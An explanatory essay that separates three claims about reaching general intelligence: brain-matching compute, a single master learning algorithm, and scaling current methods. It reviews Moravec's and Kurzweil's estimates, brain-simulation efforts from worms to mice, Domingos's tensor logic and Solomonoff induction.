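# Are Computing Power and a Single Learning Algorithm Enough for General Intelligence?

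## Three separate claims about what general intelligence requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and perform the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, trace the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any job that calls for human intelligence. Gubrud's wording joined a statement about hardware to a statement about ability, and arguments about how to build such a machine have mixed the two ever since. Three claims recur in those arguments:

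1. AI will match people once computers match the human brain's speed. That point is the brain-matching milestone.
2. One learning algorithm, with enough data, can produce every mental ability.
3. Making present AI systems larger will lead to general intelligence, without any fundamentally new idea.

Any one of the three claims could be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. They are easy to confuse because they combine into one appealing argument. It holds that the brain shows some finite amount of computation is enough for human thought, that a single learning procedure could turn computation and experience into every ability, and that today's AI already contains that procedure, so all that remains is to build more and bigger computers.

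### Some computing terms

Computers do most AI arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which use a format similar to scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two of these numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is also the unit for a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the unit for speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the total.

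The V100 is a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put its speed at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour (3,600 seconds). Ten V100s together are ten times as fast, so they perform the same amount of computation in six minutes.

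AI developers call this kind of computation compute, and they use most of it for neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, which researchers called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight, and what the network can do depends on these values. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

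During training, a learning algorithm sets the network's parameters automatically. Each time the network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters so that the next output is a little better. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over a hundred independent experts. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,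 Risks, and Safeguards* cites the same report for the estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. One V100 chip would need about 32,000 years to do that much arithmetic, so a hundred thousand of them running at full speed throughout would need a little under four months.

Inference means running the trained model, for instance when someone asks it to plan a trip. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it answers. Inference used to take little compute compared with training, but newer "reasoning" systems use much more for each answer because they write out intermediate steps first.

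The difference between training and inference matters a great deal for comparisons with the brain. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s concerns how fast a computer should be to run software as capable as a person. It doesn't cover how many FLOP it takes to produce that software, which can be a very large number because training runs the system over and over. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about five million games.

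### Necessary, sufficient, or merely useful for forecasting

A condition is necessary for general intelligence if no one can achieve general intelligence without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. A quantity can also help predict general intelligence without being necessary or sufficient for it. For example, shoe size predicts how well children read because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better.

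Few people argue that matching the brain's computing power is enough on its own for general intelligence. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known forecasts based on this milestone, both recognised that fast hardware also needs the right software, and both gave further reasons to expect that software to be developed. Carlsmith's best guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

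Evidence from the brain cannot establish that brain-level speed is necessary for general intelligence. Carlsmith compares the problem to bridging a river when the only bridge you can study contains 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many are needed, because a cleverer design might use far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, the "equivalent" number of bricks has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the bricks have to do. A machine might therefore reach general intelligence at well below the brain's speed, or run far faster than the brain without ever reaching it.

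Brain compute estimates are more defensible when used for forecasting. If the compute needed to train a system is fairly regularly related to the compute needed to run it, a brain estimate gives a rough idea of what training would cost and when somebody could afford it. This doesn't require anything special to happen when computers reach the brain's speed. The forecast can still be wrong if the assumed relation is wrong or if the bottleneck is something other than arithmetic, since FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or how fast data moves in and out of it.

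The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the single-algorithm claim its best-known name, the master algorithm. In Inverse's *Master Algorithm Is the Future of Machine Learning*, he stated the thesis that "there is a learning algorithm that can discover any knowledge from data." This covers what people have learned from experience, what evolution has built into them, and discoveries nobody has made yet, such as a cure for cancer. The thesis goes beyond general intelligence as most people define it, since no human knows all of that.

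The thesis is that a single algorithm would be sufficient if it had enough data. strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* quotes Domingos's condition as "enough of the right kind of data". If that is more than anyone could collect, the algorithm might exist but have no practical use. The thesis also does not make a single algorithm necessary, since a machine with twenty specialised learning procedures could be just as capable. It is of little use for forecasting, because it does not indicate when the algorithm would be discovered. Domingos readily conceded that only trying would show whether the idea was right.

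A single learning algorithm is different from a single system that can do everything, because an algorithm can work across several tasks even if each set of parameters it trains is narrow. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to beat specialised programs at several board games. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that what AlphaZero learned about chess would not help it at Othello, though the same way of learning could be applied afresh to either game.

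The scaling claim is that scaling up a particular set of methods will be sufficient for general intelligence. These methods train large neural networks on broad data, then by reinforcement learning, and give them tools and extra compute when they answer. The strength of the claim depends on which methods it includes. Until about 2025, most improvement came from larger models, more data and more compute in pre-training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute at the time of use. Someone who said in 2022 that bigger pre-training runs would be enough was relying on fewer methods than someone who now says that scaling all of them will be.

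Opponents differ in the same way. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that human-level AI will come "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), which leaves open whether large computers will matter to whatever approach does work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of a return to an age of research "just with big computers", which suggests he thinks scale is still necessary but no longer enough. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, takes a position between the two, giving roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Someone who agrees with LeCun can still use scaling trends for forecasting, because a trend may predict next year's models well without continuing all the way to general intelligence.

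### How the claims come apart

The table sets out some combinations. The last two rows describe consistent positions and are not attributed to anyone in particular.

| Position | Brain-matching milestone | Single learning algorithm | Scaling present methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro Domingos, 2015 | Not part of the thesis | Yes, once someone builds it | No; existing schools must first be united |
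| David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research | Not part of the argument | Leans yes: learning by trial and error | No; relies too much on human data |
| Carlsmith | Useful evidence, given the right software | Takes no position | Takes no position |
| Scaling optimist who ignores the brain | Worthless as a guide | Can leave it open | Yes |
| Believer in brain-like hardware and many specialised mechanisms | Yes, with the right software | No | No |

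Domingos is the clearest example of someone who believes in a single algorithm but denies that anyone has it. Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015) describes five schools of machine learning: symbolic rules, neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian networks (which reason with probabilities) and reasoning by analogy. The master algorithm was meant to unite all five, of which neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, were only one.

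If scaling produced general intelligence, that would give only limited support to the single-algorithm claim, because current methods combine next-word prediction with reinforcement learning and outside tools, which could be counted as one algorithm or several. It also would not show that the method could discover all knowledge. We would learn almost nothing from it about the brain-matching milestone until someone compared the successful system's compute with the brain's.

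### What counts as general intelligence

All three claims are about general intelligence, but people define that term differently. One family of definitions is based on performance across the tasks that people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores ten abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth 10%. In their 2025 test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they compare a system with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could outperform the median person on every faculty and still fall well short of the 99th percentile, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

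ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of general intelligence, instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This follows François Chollet's argument that intelligence lies in acquiring skills efficiently. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans".

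Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Astra had a good case if AGI is defined by skill acquisition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar games without instructions and needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

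By November the successor, GPT-6.2, had reached 100% on the same benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Although one organisation's tasks are a small sample of "most economically valuable work", the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have already passed the economic threshold.

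Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived much earlier, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts his view with that of Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher who thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet first. Bach's complaint is about how much training data a system needs, which is a different kind of efficiency from the one ARC Prize measures. Astra's low action count covers only what it did inside each game, not what it had learned beforehand.

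The definition of general intelligence also affects which of the three claims could be true. Gubrud's wording excludes any machine slower than the brain, so it makes brain-level speed necessary without any evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten abilities, so a machine that reasoned perfectly but very slowly could score no more than 90%. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed separately, so the same machine might match people on every faculty they list. A large collection of specialised programs, each with its own way of learning, would meet the economic definition if it was autonomous and outperformed people at enough kinds of work. Whether a single algorithm could have done the same would then hardly matter. The scaling claim is most vulnerable on efficiency. Someone who cares only about performance can accept a system that needs thousands of lifetimes of reading,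 but by Bach's standard needing that much text counts against the system, and training it on more would not help.

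## The view that matching the brain's speed is the milestone

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his case for the brain-matching milestone on the history of AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he observed that AI systems tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. If that pattern holds, the date of human-level AI depends mainly on how much computing the brain does and when that much becomes affordable. Moravec measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so his figures are only roughly comparable with FLOP/s.

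### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody could count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system whose job engineers had already programmed a computer to do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its roughly 100 million neurons process the image and send the results to the rest of the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in brightness across one small patch of the image, or from one moment to the next. In effect, the retina makes a million edge and motion detections per image, and Moravec estimated that it processes about ten images a second.

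Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image.
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

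The last step is the least secure, because it assumes that a given volume of brain does about as much useful computing as the same volume of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which raised his estimate tenfold. Estimates from other methods differ by far more.

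Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second was for efficient programs that do the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons without representing the individual cells. He thought it was probably too low for imitating every neuron. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second, and a neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time.

### Moravec's supporting evidence

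Robot vision had improved as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Moravec expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, because 10-MIPS machines could already do it in about an hour, and a machine a thousand times faster would take a few seconds. This supports the idea that faster computers can do more, at least in vision. But the evidence stops at a ten-thousandth of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain, so it can't confirm that computers would match human ability at that speed.

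Moravec also used chess to compare computers with the brain. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two about equal. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If his estimate from the retina had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible, so the chess result adds little support for the estimate.

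His argument from memory is independent of his argument from the retina. Throughout the history of computing, machines had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, because buyers found machines with much less memory too limited and those with much more too slow. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which corresponds to 100 million MIPS at the same ratio. The two estimates agree strikingly well, but one byte per synapse was a guess, and a ratio that suits computer buyers need not apply to brains.

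Moravec also had to explain why AI had disappointed people for decades while computers improved enormously. He answered that AI researchers had not been using the faster machines. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) describes how they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, while a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS, which he rated as insect-level. After 1990 the power available to AI programs began to double every year, and machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Chess was the main exception, since computer companies kept lending their best machines to it, and chess programs improved steadily throughout. That comparison favours Moravec, although chess suits brute-force search unusually well.

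By his figures, the fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain, and he expected their successors to pass it in about ten years. He doubted that anyone would use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and were more valuable for scientific work than for imitating a single person. Human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was doubling every year, so he expected that to happen in the 2020s.

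### Kurzweil's version

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) reached a similar date by counting connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil thought such differences hardly affected the forecast, because if computing power doubles every year, a 200-fold increase takes less than eight years. He expected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. This assumed that hardware for neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than general-purpose computing, which he thought would bring the date forward by about six years.

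Kurzweil called hardware of this capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, but his own evidence casts doubt on whether it is necessary. He described Lloyd Watts's working computer model of part of the human hearing system, and noted that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could in theory perform. If the rest of the brain were like that, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be far more than necessary.

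The second half required a separate argument about software, which Kurzweil described in Edge's *The Singularity* as the more controversial part. His main answer was to reverse engineer the brain. Scientists would scan it in ever finer detail, eventually with blood-cell-sized robots in its capillaries. From these scans, scientists would work out the methods each region uses and rebuild them in software. They would not have to copy every connection. A full description of one brain might take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome, with its repetitions removed, specifies the initial design in about 100 million bytes. Kurzweil inferred that each region repeats a few patterns many times and that experience supplies the rest. His second route was to evolve and train neural networks that could eventually read all of the world's literature.

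Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case from the same parts: estimates of the brain's processing power, dates for equivalent hardware, and ways of creating the software. In all three versions, the hardware date is the easier part to calculate, and the forecast could fail because of the software.

### The worm that nobody can simulate

The main objection is that people could have fast enough hardware and still not know how to write the right program. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He thought the field lacked a theory, and joked that finding it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

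One way to test the objection is to consider a brain so small that speed can't be the obstacle. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. It crawls, searches for food, follows chemical traces, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, its nervous system would need about 0.3 MIPS, less than an AI laboratory had in 1970. That rate is probably too low for modelling individual cells, but even a rate a million times higher would use less than 1% of the V100 chip's speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) confirms that consumer hardware easily covers the computing and memory a worm simulation needs.

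The worm's wiring is also known. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, including about 5,000 chemical synapses, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across the range of situations it can handle.

OpenWorm, the longest-running attempt, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Its simulated worm can crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues found that signals in the model ran from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not respond to what it touched or smelled. They also found that following chemicals, seeking a preferred temperature and learning were still goals. The roadmap OpenWorm (2026) drew up in February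 goes from a 302-neuron simulation to a complete organism of 959 cells, most of it still to be built.

BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, does connect the brain, body and surroundings in a loop. It steers a simulated body with 96 muscles towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its developers adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Peking University, where some of the team work, lists more complex senses and behaviours as future work.

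The obstacle is missing data. A wiring map shows which neurons touch, but it gives little information about how strongly one affects another, and it omits chemical signals that spread outside the synapses. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled along routes that the map did not predict. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. These networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

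This is strong evidence that brain-level speed is not enough for copying a brain. It also weakens Kurzweil's main answer about software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his 2005 book as holding that the ability to model the brain follows closely behind the tools and data for observing it. With the worm, the map came decades before any good model. His defenders can reply that the map was the wrong data, since tools for switching individual neurons on and off reached worm research only in 2005. They can also say that the worm may be unusually hard to model for its size. Moravec noted that each neuron in a small invertebrate seems to have its own fixed links and function, so such an animal offers few of the repeated patterns that Kurzweil hoped to exploit in human brains.

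### Flies, mice and human-scale simulations

Larger simulations have advanced quickly, and some look more impressive than the worm. In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, showed a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The company claimed that a complete copy of a fly's brain was driving the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections from a real wiring map, but the team chose by hand how a few of its outputs would steer the body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The model does not learn, and activity in its visual system has little effect on what the fly does.

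An experiment published that August shows that realistic movement proves little about whether a brain simulation is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons, then used reinforcement learning to train another network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the trained network had done all the learning, and that random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's. Good behaviour therefore counts in a brain simulation's favour only if the simulation also matches the animal's internal activity and responses to interference.

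Speed does become a constraint with mammals. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, according to GeekWire. That is 4,000 times Moravec's estimate for a human brain and 20 times Kurzweil's. Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that Fugaku still took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The simulated cortex was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, so it had no task to perform.

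Human-scale simulations use much simpler neurons. A Chinese team ran a network of 86 billion neurons on more than 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. According to Futurism, researchers at Jülich in Germany have run a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer. These networks have little besides size in common with a particular person's brain. The Chinese team inferred its network's connections from scans that average over huge numbers of cells, because no detailed map of a human brain exists. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

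The hardware requirements also show how different copying a brain is from what Moravec had in mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, even with simplified neurons. Moravec gave the same figure for a human brain, which has over a thousand times as many neurons. A single recent graphics chip is fast enough for the mouse simulation, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and the simulation would need one to two terabytes. At this scale, the main hardware limits are memory and the speed of communication between chips.

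### Building a mind without copying a brain

Moravec could accept nearly all of this, because he never proposed to copy a brain. He expected programs to learn most of what they needed, and he thought faster computers made this learning practical. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. By 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that learning procedures could set them better than programmers could. For example, software for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, but ten years later the best programs learned everything from examples.

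On this view, faster computers help researchers find the missing program as well as run it. A researcher who waits an hour for each result can test only a few ideas in a day, while one who waits a few seconds can test thousands or let the computer search by itself. As early as 1974, Moravec proposed connecting a million processors into one machine to serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". He said that progress in chess similarly took a handful of good ideas, which people found by trial and error among many bad ones, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

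The digital sphinx gives this reply some support. It was worthless as a model of an animal, but it walked. To train it, its makers needed recordings of real flies for it to imitate, a simulated body for it to practise with, and enough computing power, but they did not need to understand how a fly's brain controls walking. If general intelligence can be trained in the same way, we can't infer much about when such intelligence will arrive from the failure to simulate a worm.

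McCarthy's objection still applies to the search itself. More computing power lets people try more programs, but it can't guarantee that any of them is the right kind. Chess had a clear score and a fixed set of moves, and the sphinx had real flies to imitate, but nobody has an equally exact target for general intelligence.

The reply also weakens the link between the brain's speed and the date, because an estimate of that speed doesn't include the computation needed for training. Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to train a program once and then copy it into every robot. For a robot with human-level hardware, the factory computer would run at about 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The training time would depend on how much trial and error the program needed.

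## The view that one learning algorithm is enough

To find its own program, a computer needs a procedure for turning experience into better programs. Domingos's master algorithm would be a single procedure that does this for everything. Gilbey (2015), reviewing Domingos's 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, quotes his claim that knowledge of every kind "can be derived from data by a single, universal learning algorithm". In a passage quoted in strategy+business, Domingos wrote that the algorithm would be the last thing people ever had to invent, because it would go on to invent everything else.

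### Five schools and five algorithms

Each of the five schools that Domingos hoped to unite already had a partial version of this algorithm. The slides for his talk *Machine Learning and Intelligence* pair each school with the problem it handles best.

| School | Origins | Problem it handles best | Favoured algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Logic and philosophy | Combining pieces of knowledge | Inverse deduction |
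| Connectionists | Neuroscience | Finding which part of a network caused an error | Backpropagation |
| Evolutionaries | Evolutionary biology | Discovering structure | Genetic programming |
| Bayesians | Statistics | Uncertainty | Probabilistic inference |
| Analogizers | Psychology | Similarity | Kernel machines |

In a talk at Google about the book, Domingos explained the five algorithms with small examples. Deduction goes from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". Inverse deduction starts with the two facts about Socrates and looks for a rule that connects them. A real system would use facts about many people, and could then chain the rules it found to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it learned those rules.

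Backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error and which way to adjust it. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, swaps parts between the best ones to make new programs, and adds random mutations. It can find Kepler's law relating the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun.

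Bayesian learners give each hypothesis a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. A spam filter might start by assuming that 90% of email is spam, then raise that probability for a message that contains "FREE" in capitals and lower it for one signed with a friend's name. Kernel machines judge a new case by its similarity to stored examples. If you knew only which cities belonged to each of two countries, you could draw the border using the few cities nearest to it and ignore the others.

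According to Domingos, each of the five algorithms comes with a mathematical proof that it can learn anything from enough data. He still thought none was sufficient alone, because each does badly at something another does well. For example, backpropagation adjusts the connections in a network but does not design the network, while genetic programming can build a structure from nothing.

Domingos believed the five schools of machine learning could be united because every learning algorithm has the same three parts. A representation is the formal language for expressing what the algorithm learns. An evaluation function scores each candidate model, and an optimisation method searches for the one with the best score. For the representation, Domingos proposed Markov logic, which he had helped develop. It attaches a weight to each logical rule, so a situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable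 instead of impossible. The user would choose the evaluation function. Genetic programming would then discover the rules, and backpropagation would set their weights.

Domingos told the Google audience that major ideas would still be missing even after someone had united the five schools. He said he had written the book partly so that outsiders might supply them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis found the hypothesis incoherent. In *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015), a review for SIAM News, he objected that Domingos's arguments from different sciences relied on different meanings of "single" and "universal". The argument from neuroscience depended on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, having much the same structure throughout. Yet Domingos was also willing to accept as a master algorithm a system that runs several very different algorithms and combines their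 votes, and a uniform cortex would be evidence against that kind of master algorithm.

This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because any collection of programs becomes a single program if someone adds a menu for choosing between them. The hypothesis is only interesting if "single" means that the program learns by one principle in every case. Davis also thought Domingos underestimated how much data the algorithm would need. Domingos suggested that the results of a few hundred key experiments might be enough to derive physics, which Davis considered too low by at least a factor of a hundred.

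### Tensor logic

Domingos kept working on the unification after the book. In a 2020 paper on deep learning, covered in the University of Washington's *Uncovering secrets of the “black box”* (2020), he argued that networks trained in the usual way are approximately kernel machines, which would unite two of the five schools. He made his most ambitious attempt in October 2025, and the newsletter Turing Post reports that he regards it as the closest anyone has come to the master algorithm.

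In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) proposed a programming language with only one kind of statement, the tensor equation. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list or a table. The language is based on the observation that logical rules and neural networks use nearly the same arithmetic.

Take the rule that x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z. Make one table of sisters, S, with a 1 wherever the person in the row is the sister of the person in the column and a 0 everywhere else. Make a similar table of parents, P. To find out whether Alice is Charlie's aunt, go through every possible y, multiply the entry for "Alice is y's sister" by the entry for "y is Charlie's parent", and add up the results:

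A(x,z) = step( Σ S(x,y) × P(y,z) ), adding over every y

If Alice's brother Bob is Charlie's father, Bob contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the total. More than one person may link the pair, so the step function turns any total above zero into 1, for "true". A unit in a neural network also multiplies pairs of numbers, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The main difference is that the unit's numbers can take any value, while those in the logical rule are all 0 or 1.

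Domingos used such equations to write out neural networks, logic programs, kernel machines and Bayesian networks. The transformer, the type of network behind large language models, took about a dozen. He also described a way to mix logic with analogy. The program represents each object by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar objects. The higher the "temperature" setting, the more a conclusion about one object carries over to similar objects. At zero, the program uses strict deduction. *Tensor logic* (Domingos, 2026), the journal version, presents embeddings as the main advance on Markov logic, which combined logic only with probability.

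Other researchers have begun to test the idea. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) confirmed that a rule for tracing chains of relationships gives identical results in logical and tensor form. It then applied the method to a standard database of general facts, where the task was to rank the correct answer to a query as high as possible among the candidates. Tensor logic scored 0.31 overall and 0.33 on queries that required combining several facts. A system that always ranked the correct answer third would score 0.33. These were not record scores, but the tests were meant only to check that the framework works. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) compared tensor logic with two other approaches to exact reasoning and found that only tensor logic let the programmer choose between strict and graded reasoning within one program.

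This work supports a common language for machine learning, which is much less than a master algorithm. Domingos showed that tensor logic can express any computation, as Python can. The hard part is finding the right program. For that, tensor logic mostly relies on backpropagation to learn the values in equations that somebody has already written, although one equation can stand for many possible rules and the method can invent new relations to some extent. Genetic programming, which was supposed to discover the rules in the 2015 design, isn't among the methods Domingos implemented. Strict deduction guarantees only that conclusions follow from the program's rules and facts, which may be wrong.

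### The mathematical ideal

Ray Solomonoff published a universal learning method in 1964, long before Domingos, though nobody can implement it. The method makes predictions by considering every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and giving more weight to shorter programs.

First, choose a programming language whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. Each program p has a length in bits, ℓ(p), and receives a weight of 2^−ℓ(p). That is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. Then discard every program whose output doesn't begin with the data observed so far, x, and add up the weights of the others:

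M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), adding over every program p whose output begins with x

The prediction for the next digit depends on how the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 compares to the total for those that continue with 1.

Suppose the data are 010101, and suppose, to keep the example small, that the language contains only four programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Fits the data? | Next digit |
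|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | No | – |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | Yes | 1 |
| Print 010101, then repeat 0011 | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | Yes | 0 |

The shortest program has the largest weight, but it is excluded because it doesn't match the data. The other weights are 128/4,096, 4/4,096 and 1/4,096, which add up to 133/4,096. The two programs that predict 0 have a combined weight of 129/4,096, so the probability of 0 is 129/133, or about 97%. If the next digit is 1, only the third program still matches the data, and the predictor then predicts 1 for every later digit.

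Solomonoff's method guarantees a limit on the number of mistakes the predictor can make when a program generates the data. If the program has length ℓ, it always fits the data, so M(x) never falls below 2^−ℓ. But each time the predictor gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts no higher than 1, this can happen at most ℓ times. With data from a 1,000-bit program, the predictor would therefore make at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the data went on and even if no one told it what kind of data to expect.

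No computer can carry out the full method. To calculate M(x), it would have to determine which programs eventually print the data. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell the two apart. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when it succeeds. The total would rise towards the true value, but the computer could not determine how far below that value it still was.

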